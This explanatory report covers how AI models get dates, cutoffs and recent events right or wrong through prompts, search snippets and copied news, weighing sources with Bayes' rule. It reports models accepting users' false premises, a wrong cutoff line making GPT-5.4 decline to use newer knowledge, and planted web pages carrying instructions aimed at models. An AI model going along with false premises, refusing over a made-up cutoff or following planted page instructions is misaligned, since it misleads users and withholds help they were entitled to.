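Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine models with dates from throughout 2024. The gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on math problems. These are the extremes of a whole year, so two ordinary days would usually differ by much less. No date was reliably better than another. On one Llama model, rewording the system prompt affected accuracy about as much as changing the date did, which suggests that models are sensitive to small prompt changes in general. The researchers advise testers to either remove the date or use the same one throughout and report it.

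A date meant for fiction can cause trouble if the prompt doesn't mark it as part of a story. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that most changed each model's output, and for a small Llama 3.2 model they arrived at July 1, 1963. With that date in the prompt, one of the model's answers began with the claim that the date was invalid because it came "before the birth of the computer", then went on to answer the question. Computers did exist in 1963, but the response shows why a novelist's assistant needs the line "The story takes place in July 1963" rather than "Today is July 1, 1963".

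Forecasting is a harder case. Researchers sometimes test a model's forecasts on past events whose results they already know. In 2026, they might ask a model to forecast a 2021 election using only what people knew in 2020. If the model remembers who won, the test will make it look better at forecasting than it is.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested whether a prompt can prevent this. Their basic prompt told a model that its memory ended on December 31 of a given year, that it had learned nothing later, and that it should reply with only the answer. One set of 675 questions asked about direct facts, such as whether TikTok is accessible in India (yes, under a 2020 cutoff). Another 689 multiple-choice questions asked about outcomes that a later surprise had changed. For example, Equatorial Guinea hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, but a model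 held to the past should name Morocco, the original host. A third set of 303 asked for definitions of words whose meanings had shifted. For the first two sets, the researchers kept only questions that all the models could answer correctly without a cutoff, so a failure meant that a model hadn't set aside its later knowledge.

They also tried asking the model to reason step by step, and they tested a new method in which the model first states its cutoff in one sentence and then recalls relevant facts and their years.

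| Model | Direct facts: basic prompt | Step by step | State cutoff, then recall | Changed outcomes: basic prompt | Step by step | State cutoff, then recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 71% | 80% | 39% | 33% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 71% | 74% | 51% | 25% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 78% | 79% | 62% | 61% | 70% |

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o much worse at questions with changed outcomes. It gave the real-world answer 71 percent of the time, probably because reasoning about a question leads the model to recall what actually happened. In one sample answer about El Salvador, a model described the June 2021 vote to make Bitcoin legal tender and then said it had no information after 2020.

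In a fourth set, Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 wars, battles and other events since the 13th century had ever occurred. The cutoffs were zero to nine years before each event. The new method raised the average success rate from 72 to nearly 90 percent, but the right answer was always no, so part of the gain could come from a prompt that makes the model say no more often. The changed outcomes are closer to real forecasting, and the best method still failed about three times in ten on those. Stronger models were available by 2026, but they may not forget more easily, since they may also remember more. Testing forecasts on events after the model's training cutoff is safer.

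### What users get wrong

A user can normally read the date off their device, so honest mistakes about it tend to be small. Someone still awake at 1 a.m. may call the day that has just ended "today". A traveler may give the date back home. "03/04" means March 4 to an American and April 3 to a Briton. In both Cursor cases and the home assistant's, the user had the right date and the software didn't. But we can't tell from these cases how often users are right, because people post on forums when the software is wrong.

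Users rarely get the date wrong by a large margin by accident. Someone who writes that it is 2041 is more likely to be joking, testing the model or setting up a story than to be mistaken. The travel assistant's user gives a date 21 months later than the operator's, and an operator can easily leave a line in a template unchanged for that long. The user might be lying, particularly if a later date would give them access to something, but a traveler asking about entry rules has no obvious reason to lie.

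Claims about public events are less reliable, because the user has usually heard about the event from someone else. A user may say that a country has abolished its visa requirement when one chamber of its parliament has only voted to do so. The user may be passing on a rumor or remembering last year's announcement as this year's. A claim may also start as a hypothetical. A user may write "suppose the airline has gone bankrupt" and, five messages later, ask about refunds "now that it's bankrupt". Other users make up an event to see whether the model will go along with it, or to get it to write a convincing false story.

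The model can't dismiss a user's claim about a recent event just because it doesn't recognize the event, since its training data wouldn't include anything that happened after the cutoff. A claim's strangeness isn't much of a guide either. Export controls did lead Anthropic to suspend two of its own models, but without the notice in Anthropic's prompt, a user's report of this would have sounded like a rumor.

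Users are often the best source on their own affairs, and sometimes the only one, as when a traveler says where they are or what is on their screen. But they can describe what happened accurately and still be wrong about why. In *Caching rate drop after switching to Responses API*, a developer reported that the share of input billed at a discount had fallen from 40 percent to zero, and suspected a recent move to a different OpenAI interface. The figures were right, but the cause was a line in the developer's own prompt. Records can also be more reliable than a user's memory. If a user says a payment went through on Monday and the bank's database shows Wednesday, the database is probably right. As with dates, a personal claim deserves more doubt if accepting it would unlock something.

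### How developers can supply a better date

The developer lost the discount because of a timestamp in the prompt. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer. Providers save the result in a prompt cache and charge less when the next request begins with exactly the same text, but any change means reprocessing everything after it. The developer's prompt had contained only the date until a new release added the time, down to the second, which made every request unique. The developer got the discount back by replacing the time with the word "Evening".

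OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones, so a 20,000-token prompt costs 4 cents without the cache and 0.4 cents with it. Operators have a reason to leave an old date in the prompt, since changing it can mean paying the uncached price again. Updating a date without a time adds little cost, though, because it changes only once a day, and Anthropic's caches expire after five minutes or an hour without use anyway.

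A developer who needs the exact time can put it at the end of the conversation, where it doesn't invalidate the cached text. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) recommends sending changes to the system prompt as new messages for this reason. Each timestamp adds a few tokens, and old ones stay in the conversation, so the model has to use the latest.

*Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting in test versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that adds the time after a chosen number of requests to the model and whenever the software condenses the conversation. A slow agent could still go hours between reminders, because the setting counts requests, not minutes. Since October 30, OpenAI has offered similar experimental reminders, off by default, in its Agents API for products that run longer tasks.

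Codex also has a clock tool that the model can call at any moment. Each call takes an extra step, and to make sure the model takes it, someone replying to the home assistant's owner suggested a firm rule that the model must always use the clock tool and never guess. If the clock fails in Codex, the work stops altogether. Vaughan defends this by arguing that a silent error would be worse for scheduling. Stopping seems right for deadlines but excessive for a task that hardly depends on the time.

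Both the reminders and the tool give the time in UTC, so the developer must also state the user's time zone. If the connected software shifts the time to local time before Codex formats it, as Vaughan suggests, Codex will still label the result "UTC", which would be false. It is better to include a plain line such as "The user is in Philadelphia; local time is Tuesday, August 11, 2026, 10:30 p.m. (UTC−4)". This line uses a few tokens and requires the product to know the user's location, which some users won't want to share. It may also fail if the model's maker adds its own date, as the Bogotá case shows.

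Stating the training cutoff reminds the model that its knowledge ends, but a wrong cutoff can do harm. OpenAI's documentation gives GPT-5.4's cutoff as August 31, 2025, but the model's hidden prompt gives it as June 2024. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reports that the model declined to "state reliably" anything after June 2024, so the line may have kept it from using 14 months of knowledge. The developer in *TO OPENAI* complained that a cutoff line also caused refusals when the application had supplied newer documents. Developers should copy the cutoff from the maker's documentation, update it whenever they change models, and tell the model that it may use newer material in the conversation.

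A false date needs a label that states its purpose, such as "For this exercise, treat the date as February 6, 2026." In a test, this label reveals the pretense, which may make the model behave differently than it would with a customer. A tester who omits the label for that reason has to keep every other date from reaching the model, which may be impossible if the model's maker supplies a hidden one.

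## How far can search results be trusted about recent events?

The travel assistant's best evidence against the date its operator gave comes from a web search. But a search can go wrong before the model reads any results, and the final answer rarely shows where the error occurred.

Chatbots with search are now fairly accurate on well-covered news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day the researchers collected new stories from BBC services in six languages and had a model write multiple-choice questions about details such as a place or a figure. Four of the six chatbots answered more than 90 percent of the 2,100 questions correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6 percent. On the American and Canadian questions, chatbots scored 89 to 97 percent with search and 51 to 61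 percent without it. Guessing would score 20 percent. In a one-day check in April, accuracy fell from 87 percent to about 71 percent when the chatbots weren't given answer options.

### From the query to the snippet

The model writes its own search query, and a date in that query affects which pages it finds. Suppose the traveler's destination ended visa-free entry in April 2025. The assistant's prompt gives the date as March 2025, so the model may search for "visa requirements March 2025". The search engine will favor pages from before the change, when visitors needed no visa. These pages match the operator's date, and the model may treat them as confirmation even though its own query selected them. A query without a year is safer when the year is in doubt.

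Suzgun and colleagues put the true date into every question ("Today is February 10, 2026"), so their scores don't show how well a model would do if it had the wrong date. They tested other errors with 100 extra questions, each of which changed one detail of a real story, such as who did something or when, and included the option "Insufficient information to answer".

| Model | Ordinary questions answered correctly | Questions with a false detail answered correctly | False details noticed |
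|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than chance. The researchers attribute this to models accepting the user's version of events and then searching for material that fits it. The questions were designed to mislead, so ordinary memory slips probably do less harm, and all four models date from 2025. Still, a wrong year in a query is the same kind of error, and the operator or the model can introduce it as easily as the user can.

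The search engine answers a query from an index, a store of web pages that a program called a crawler copied earlier, rather than from the live web. A crawler may return to a large news site every few minutes but to a small consulate's site only after weeks. If the consulate changed its visa page yesterday, the index may still hold last month's text.

Publishers can also ask crawlers not to access their sites, and the BBC restricts many AI companies' crawlers. Although all the test questions came from BBC stories, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2 percent of its answers. Grok 4 cited it in 28.5 percent, which may only mean that its crawler complies with fewer of these requests. A model that can't get the original story has to rely on someone else's account of it. This often works, and Claude still answered 90 percent of the questions correctly, but the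 other account may leave out the detail that matters.

Next, the engine ranks the pages in its index by how well they match the query and by signals such as how many sites link to them and how new they are. A page on the right topic can rank high even if it lacks the right fact. One Hindi question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent, but the models found English pages that gave 10 to 12 percent. All six models did worst in Hindi, with an average of 79 percent compared with 89 to 91 percent elsewhere. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent their queries from the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the ranking.

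Many search tools then cut each page down to a snippet. The software typically picks the passages that most closely match the query, up to a length limit, but sometimes it uses a description written by the site's owner instead. If the travel assistant searches for "visa-free entry", the snippet may be just the sentence "Visitors may enter visa-free for up to 90 days." The next sentence on the page might be "This arrangement ended on April 10, 2025", but the software may leave it out because it shares no important word with the query.

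An extract can also omit the date, which usually appears only near the top of the page. If it starts in the middle of a sentence, it can lose a "not". *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) quotes a page saying that the Artemis II mission "will not land on the moon or even go into lunar orbit". An extract that began just after "not" would reverse the meaning. Google's summary did say that Artemis II orbits the Moon, though the error could equally have come from the model misreading the page.

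A search snippet can also leave out whom it describes. One of the altered questions Suzgun and colleagues used was about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The article described the nine people who died as a group of friends and their mountain guides, but the question asked about the six survivors and offered that description as a possible answer. A model given only the description, without the sentence before it, couldn't have determined which group it referred to.

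### Errors in the search, the reading and the source

Suzgun and colleagues sorted the 1,497 errors in their main test by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| The search found a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but its answer was malformed | 9.2% |
| The model preferred its own reasoning or beliefs to what it found | 8.2% |
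| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right page | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

More than 70 percent of the errors arose in finding the page, and few in reading it. This division is rougher than it looks in the table, because the three language models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5 percent of them. The chatbot also writes the query and chooses among the results, so it is partly responsible for a bad search. The researchers think confusion about dates caused more than the 1.8 percent of errors listed for it, because much of it was counted in the "related page" row.

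The test also couldn't detect errors in the BBC's articles, because it used them as the answer key. One article gave the length of the India–Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles. The usual figure of 4,096 kilometers, or about 2,545 miles, matched a different option, so a model that chose this more precise figure was marked wrong.

An AI model can get recent events wrong because its source is out of date or because it misreads a correct source, and a newer source would fix only the first problem. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalog of errors that the European Broadcasting Union compiled with the BBC, has examples of both. Microsoft's Copilot told a Canadian broadcaster that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. It had correctly reported a 2023 article, which was out of date by 2025. Google's Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as a mere possibility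 in mid-2025, even though it cited a White House page that had the correct information.

Xu and colleagues checked only whether AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, matched their sources. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. They divided these into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages that its summary cited. The pages supported 89 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.7 percent, and disagreed with each other about 1.4 percent. The other 7 percent appeared on none of the cited pages. The team couldn't collect posts from social media sites. If those posts supported every unsupported claim in the summaries that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11 percent to about 5 percent.

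*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of the same Google feature on health questions, gives a much lower estimate, with the cited page supporting only 56.7 percent of the statements that had a citation. The results probably differ because Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the summary cited, while the health audit checked the page cited for the particular statement. The focus on health doesn't explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues found support for 95 percent of health claims. A reader who follows a claim's link may therefore find no support there, even when another page cited in the summary supports the claim well.

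### Older and better-known figures

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found significant issues in 45 percent of AI answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 and rated 2,709 answers. People still often quote the 45 percent figure, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated it in July 2026.

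The 45 percent covers answers with any significant issue, not just factual errors. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent of answers, and sourcing problems 31 percent. Gemini accounted for many of the sourcing problems, which appeared in 72 percent of its answers, compared with under 25 percent for each of the other three assistants. Each question also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. An ordinary user wouldn't do this, and it created extra chances to credit a source wrongly. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with any significant issue had fallen from 51 to 37 percent in about six months.

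Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll had changed from day to day, so the web was full of figures that had once been correct but were now outdated.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) describes a harder test by the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, though they didn't score the date. Over 60 percent of the 1,600 answers were wrong, and error rates ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt 15 times and never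 declined to answer. The test measured how well the tools could trace a quotation, not how well they could answer questions about the news.

These studies measured different things, so their results don't give a single number. Together they support using search for the main facts of a prominent event, but they give much less reason to rely on it for local details, changing figures or claims that a particular page is the source.

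### Four dates on one page

A web page can have four different dates, and a search result often shows only one of them without a label.

| Date | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When something happened or should happen | It can be later than the page: a 2024 notice may give April 2025 as the start of a visa rule |
| Publication | When the page first appeared | A copy on another site gets a new date |
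| Last edit | When a person or program last changed the page | Correcting a typo can make an old page look new |
| Crawl | When the search engine copied the page | A crawler can copy a ten-year-old page this morning |

The "page age" that Anthropic's search tool returns is the date a page was last updated. Today's date can't be earlier than a page's genuine publication, edit or crawl date, but it can be earlier than the date of an event the page describes, because people write about future events too.

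A recently edited or crawled page can still contain outdated facts. The travel assistant might find a visa page from 2024 whose owner redesigned the site in October 2026, making a two-year-old rule look two months old. Live pages cause the reverse problem, because they can change after a search summary cites them. Xu and colleagues found support for only 48 percent of claims in their climate category, which mostly concerned the weather. Google's summary had probably given the right temperature, but the forecast had changed by the time the team's crawler reached the cited page, sometimes days later.

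Suzgun and colleagues saw models confuse the date of an event with the date of the article about it, and the date of a decree with the date of the vote before it. Models can also repeat outdated predictions. In June 2025, Copilot told a Ukrainian broadcaster that two astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February". That was a reasonable expectation when it was written, but by June the astronauts were already home.

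Search results about annual events can also mislead, because last year's page looks so much like this year's. Google's summary gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars, but the only cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Xu and colleagues classed the support for this claim as "vague" and counted it among the 89 percent, so their figure includes some claims whose evidence comes from the wrong year.

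Two pages can also give different dates and both be right. Netflix dated Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* to 2024 and *The Hollywood Reporter* to 2023. The film opened in a few cinemas in the last days of 2023 and reached Netflix in the first days of 2024, so the year depends on which release is counted.

### Ten results from one report

News agencies such as AFP and Reuters sell their reports to other outlets, which print them with few changes. Ten matching search results may therefore come from one reporter, and if that reporter got a number wrong, all ten will repeat the error. The other nine pages add little evidence to the first, though the repetition may sway a model.

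Chatbots often don't show that a report was copied from another source. When Perplexity answered a question about the Myanmar earthquake, it credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with reports that RTBF had taken almost entirely from news agencies. The Tow Center found that Perplexity Pro cited republished copies of *Texas Tribune* articles in three of ten cases, even though Perplexity and the *Tribune* were partners. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler. Blocking a crawler therefore makes a model more likely to find a copy of a report, under another outlet's name and perhaps with a later date.

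A reader can often recognize copies by a shared byline, the same quotations in the same order, or the same unusual mistake. Software that rewrites articles removes most of these signs. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9 percent of new articles were partly or wholly machine-written, usually with no notice to readers. Some of these articles may be sound, but a program that rewords other pages adds no new observation of the event. Gemini has even cited its own output, linking to a shared conversation with Gemini to support a statement that Greenland was not for sale.

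People who want chatbots to repeat a falsehood can easily put the same story on many websites and word it like the questions users are likely to ask. This should work best in the first hours after an event, when few reliable pages cover it. The planted pages may also contain instructions aimed at the model, which it has no obligation to follow.

The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how well chatbots resist such stories. They put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). In June 2026, Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv and accounts aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot caught the false premise. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports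 that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

This result is far better than the models' results on the altered BBC questions, probably because journalists refute well-known propaganda and a search finds their articles. Journalists rarely write articles to correct a small mistake about an avalanche. The test also had only thirty questions, all about falsehoods that the testers already knew about.

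### Which pages to trust about the present

The best source for a rule is usually the website of the body that made it. A travel site can misreport a visa requirement, but the immigration authority sets the requirement. The authority's site may still be slow to update, and official pages are less reliable on matters in which the institution has an interest. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy, and its answer left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office.

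News agencies are better than encyclopedias for what happened today, because they publish quickly, mark each report with a time and issue corrections. Each report is right only as of that time, so a model should give a death toll together with its date. An encyclopedia article is useful for putting an event in order with earlier ones. Wikipedia's volunteers tend to update an article about a head of state within minutes, but an article that few people read can stay unchanged for years, and the edit date at the bottom doesn't show which sentence changed.

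Forums are good for things that people notice before any institution reports them, such as a website outage. They are poor support for general claims, though ChatGPT once relied on a Reddit thread to explain voting in eastern Germany. An undated page can support facts that change slowly, such as the height of a mountain, but it can't show that anything is true now unless it mentions an event whose date the model knows.

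Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1. The sites cited in Google's summaries averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of ordinary search results, but the first three links scored slightly higher than the summaries' sources. On health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* found that the summaries favored commercial publishers such as WebMD over academic and government sites. Credibility scores of this kind apply to a whole website, so a BBC page from 2006 gets the same score as one from this morning.

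### What opening the page adds

Copilot had that problem in 2025, when a BBC journalist asked it whether to worry about bird flu. Its answer included "a vaccine trial is underway in Oxford", with a link to a BBC health page. If its search tool had returned only the page's title and a sentence about the trial, a model would have had no reason to doubt that sentence, because the site is reputable and the sentence is in the present tense and closely matches the query.

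When the model opens the page, it finds that the article dates from 2006. The sentence now supports a different answer, that a trial was under way in Oxford 19 years earlier. The article may also name the vaccine or the researchers, and the model could then search for how the trial ended. If it found nothing newer, it could report the old trial with its date or leave it out. The page might also include an agency's byline, a correction or a qualification that the snippet left out.

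Opening every result would be slow and expensive, because a whole page can run to thousands of tokens, while a snippet may take fewer than a hundred. Opening a page also helps only if the model uses what it reads. When asked who the pope was in May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and then added that he had died on April 21.

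## How should conflicting reports about the present be combined?

Suppose the travel assistant does use what it reads. It has opened a credible page of entry rules dated November 2026, while its prompt still gives March 2025 and the user has mentioned December. The model can work out how far each report should shift its belief about the date, whereas ranking the sources would mean using one report and ignoring the rest. The calculation is short enough to do by hand.

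### A worked example

Suppose either the operator's date of March 2025 is right or the "later date" is, meaning that it is now November 2026 or later. Before the search, the odds of the later date against the operator's date are 1 to 50. The prompt is then badly out of date in one of every 51 requests like this one, or about 2 percent. That makes the operator about as reliable as the one imagined earlier, who was right in 980 of 1,000 requests. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

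Suppose the model runs a search in each of 5,100 such requests, 100 with a stale date and 5,000 with a correct one. Where the date is stale, it finds a credible page dated November 2026 nine times in ten, or in 90 requests. Where the date is correct, only a forgery or a mistake could produce such a page. If that happens 1 percent of the time, the model finds one in 50 requests. The later date is therefore right in 90 of the 140 requests where the model finds such a page, so the odds in its favor are now 1.8 to 1, or 64 percent.

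Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 50 by 90 gives the same result. The 90 is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the later date is right (90 percent) divided by the chance of seeing it if the later date is wrong (1 percent). Multiplying odds by likelihood ratios is Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability.

A second page that someone wrote independently multiplies the odds by 90 again, to 162 to 1. A copy of the first page leaves the odds near 1.8 to 1, because it is as likely to turn up in the 50 requests where the first page is wrong as in the 90 where it is right. If a user is 20 times as likely to mention December 2026 when the later date is right, one page and the user's remark together bring the odds to 36 to 1.

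The result also depends on how the date got into the prompt. The table adds two other operators, one whose template looks old and one whose software fills in the date from a clock.

| Evidence for the later date | Old template (starts at 1 to 5) | Typical prompt (1 to 50) | Date from a clock (1 to 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 17% | 2% | 0.02% |
| One page | 95% | 64% | 2% |
| One page and a copy of it | about 95% | about 64% | about 2% |
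| One page and the user | 99.7% | 97% | 26% |
| Two independent pages | 99.9% | 99.4% | 62% |
| Two independent pages and the user | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97% |

The exact factors matter less than they may seem. If each page multiplied the odds by only 20 instead of 90, two pages would still raise the odds that a typical prompt's date is wrong to 8 to 1, or 89 percent. With a factor of 90 for each page, the operator's date would remain the more likely one only if such dates were badly wrong less than once in about 8,100 requests. A date from a working clock might be that reliable, but a date that someone typed is not.

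### When nobody knows how reliable a page is

To use a factor of 90, the model must know how often pages like this one are wrong, and it rarely does. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, describe a source by how often it makes a report when the report is true and how often it makes the same report when it is false. Only the ratio of these two rates affects belief. A source that seldom reports anything but never makes a false report is completely convincing when it does report. Even a consistent liar is informative if the listener knows about the lying, because the listener can believe the opposite.

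In a simple model by Bovens and Hartmann, a source of unknown quality is either perfectly reliable or a "randomizer", whose answers have nothing to do with the facts. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares this model with a rival. Suppose a page has a 90 percent chance of being reliable, and a randomizer would make this particular claim one time in ten. The probability that the page makes the claim is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 if the claim is true and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it is false, a ratio of 91. On a yes-or-no question, where a randomizer says yes half the time, the ratio falls to 19. A page that gives a specific date or score is therefore better evidence than an equally reliable page that only answers yes.

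In this model, a surprising report also lowers trust in its source. With starting odds of 1 to 50, the first page's chance of being reliable drops from 90 to 64 percent if it is dated November 2026. If a second, independent page has a similar date, that chance rises to 98 percent, because two pages with random dates would seldom agree. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) describes a related pattern, "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses can sometimes make an unlikely story more believable than a likelier one.

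A model should keep a surprising page and check other sources before deciding whether to reject it. If it discards each surprising page as it arrives, it can't use any agreement between them as evidence.

The rival model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows for sources that lie systematically. Awkwardly, it implies that a listener who already expects a source to be wrong will treat its report as evidence against the claim. Merdes and colleagues conclude from their simulations that neither model solves the basic problem of learning whom to trust from testimony alone. This problem is serious for a language model because nearly all its information about the present is testimony, and a clock tool is valuable partly because it provides an exception.

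### What counts as a second source

Multiplying by 90 twice is correct only if an error on one page doesn't make an error on the other more likely. Bovens and Hartmann call a source independent if it reports what it observed itself and was not influenced by the other reports or the facts behind them. In their example of a murder inquiry, one witness says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but that is weak evidence that they are true if the witnesses agreed on the story beforehand, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest.

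A footnote in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) recalls Wittgenstein's man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Buying a different paper that used the same agency report would help him a little more, presumably because another editor might have caught a mistake. Dependence therefore comes in degrees. For measurements whose errors follow a bell curve with equal spread, a formula gives the effective number of sources:

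effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent reports to 1 for copies. Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more reports with the same correlation can't raise that number above 2.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) cite this formula in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* and calculate exact values for true-or-false reports. In their setup, each report is right 65 percent of the time and three reports from one source agree. The three count as 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and 1 if the reports are copies. The popular advice to count each source once is therefore exact for copies but discards evidence otherwise. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 that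 instruction with reports whose errors were unrelated, it followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and its probabilities were less accurate than without it. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes both the error of counting evidence twice by mistaking a relayed report for a new observation and the error of discarding evidence by mistaking a new observation for a relayed report.

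Copying is common enough in the news for this to matter. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because their sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and many near-copies fell outside it. Of 150 matched pairs that they labeled with an AI assistant's help, 52 carried the same agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, and 27 were false matches.

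Their software found copies by comparing runs of five words. It caught 92 percent of reprints that had lost their agency credit and last paragraphs, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. Another test, based on how many of the names in the later article were missing from the earlier one, caught most machine rewrites but only 17 percent of ordinary articles derived from a shared source. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proves that if two different histories of copying could produce exactly the same text, no rule that uses only the text can tell them apart.

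The dependence among the travel assistant's own sources is harder to see. Its stored knowledge favors March 2025 whether or not that date is right, so its agreement with the operator is almost no evidence for the date (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopted a source's error more often when it matched an answer they already favored, and calls this the most dangerous case. A prompt that went out of date soon after the model's release contains this kind of error. The user's remark may not be independent either, for instance if the user took the date from the assistant's earlier reply.

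### Algorithms for finding the truth among copiers

Database researchers faced this problem years before it arose for language models, when they began to merge facts from thousands of websites. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right about all five. Two of the others copied from a third and added errors of their own, and a majority vote gets three employers wrong.

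The method detects copying by looking for shared mistakes. Independent sources often agree on the correct answer because there is only one, but they seldom make the same mistake. Suppose independent sources err 20 percent of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80 percent of its entries. Under the paper's equations, a shared correct answer multiplies the odds that one source copied the other by only 1.2, while a shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 400.

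The algorithm then reduces a likely copier's vote. If three sources agree, and each pair has a 40 percent chance of being linked by copying, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, or 2.14 in total. The algorithm also weights each vote by its source's accuracy. On a question with n possible wrong answers, a source with accuracy A multiplies the odds for its answer by nA/(1 − A). With an accuracy of 0.9 and ten possible wrong answers, this factor is 90, the value used for each page in the worked example.

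Identifying the copiers and identifying the wrong answers each depend on the other, so the algorithm starts with a guess about both and recalculates each from the other until the results settle. Dong and colleagues tested it on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book, and checked 100 books against their covers. Majority voting got 71 percent right. Allowing for copying raised this to 83 percent, and also allowing for the stores' accuracy and for near-identical answers raised it to 89 percent.

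They also simulated an attack on 25 honest sources. A thousand sources that copied one liar could not make the algorithm accept any false value. But six sources could do so when they copied only half of their other entries and filled in the rest at random, which made them look independent. Metales and colleagues likewise leave open the case of outlets that coordinate on a falsehood without copying one another.

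These methods suit a search company better than a model in a conversation, because the algorithm needs sources that overlap on many facts and an assistant usually has a handful of pages about one question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) adapts the approach to systems that feed retrieved documents to a model, weighting each source's vote by its estimated reliability. The search software can also remove copies before the model reads the results. Metales and colleagues planted false claims among 15,084 real articles and showed a small open model, phi4, only one report from each group of copies. The share of copied false claims it accepted fell from 57–67 percent to 9 percent, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

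### Why the latest credible date deserves special weight

Reports about the date differ from most other reports because a genuine document shows only the earliest date the present could be. A page from November 2026 shows that the present is no earlier than November 2026, but it could be much later, since old documents remain available. The travel assistant would find pages from March 2025 about as easily in December 2026 as in March 2025, so each one has a likelihood ratio near 1, and fifty of them are no better. A majority vote among the dates in a set of search results therefore makes no sense.

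According to Bayer, Haber and Stornetta's *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), a document can be shown to date from after a certain moment only if it reports events that nobody could have predicted, and from before a certain moment only if it caused something that others could observe, such as a newspaper notice. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) illustrates the first, easier case with kidnappers who photograph a hostage holding that day's paper.

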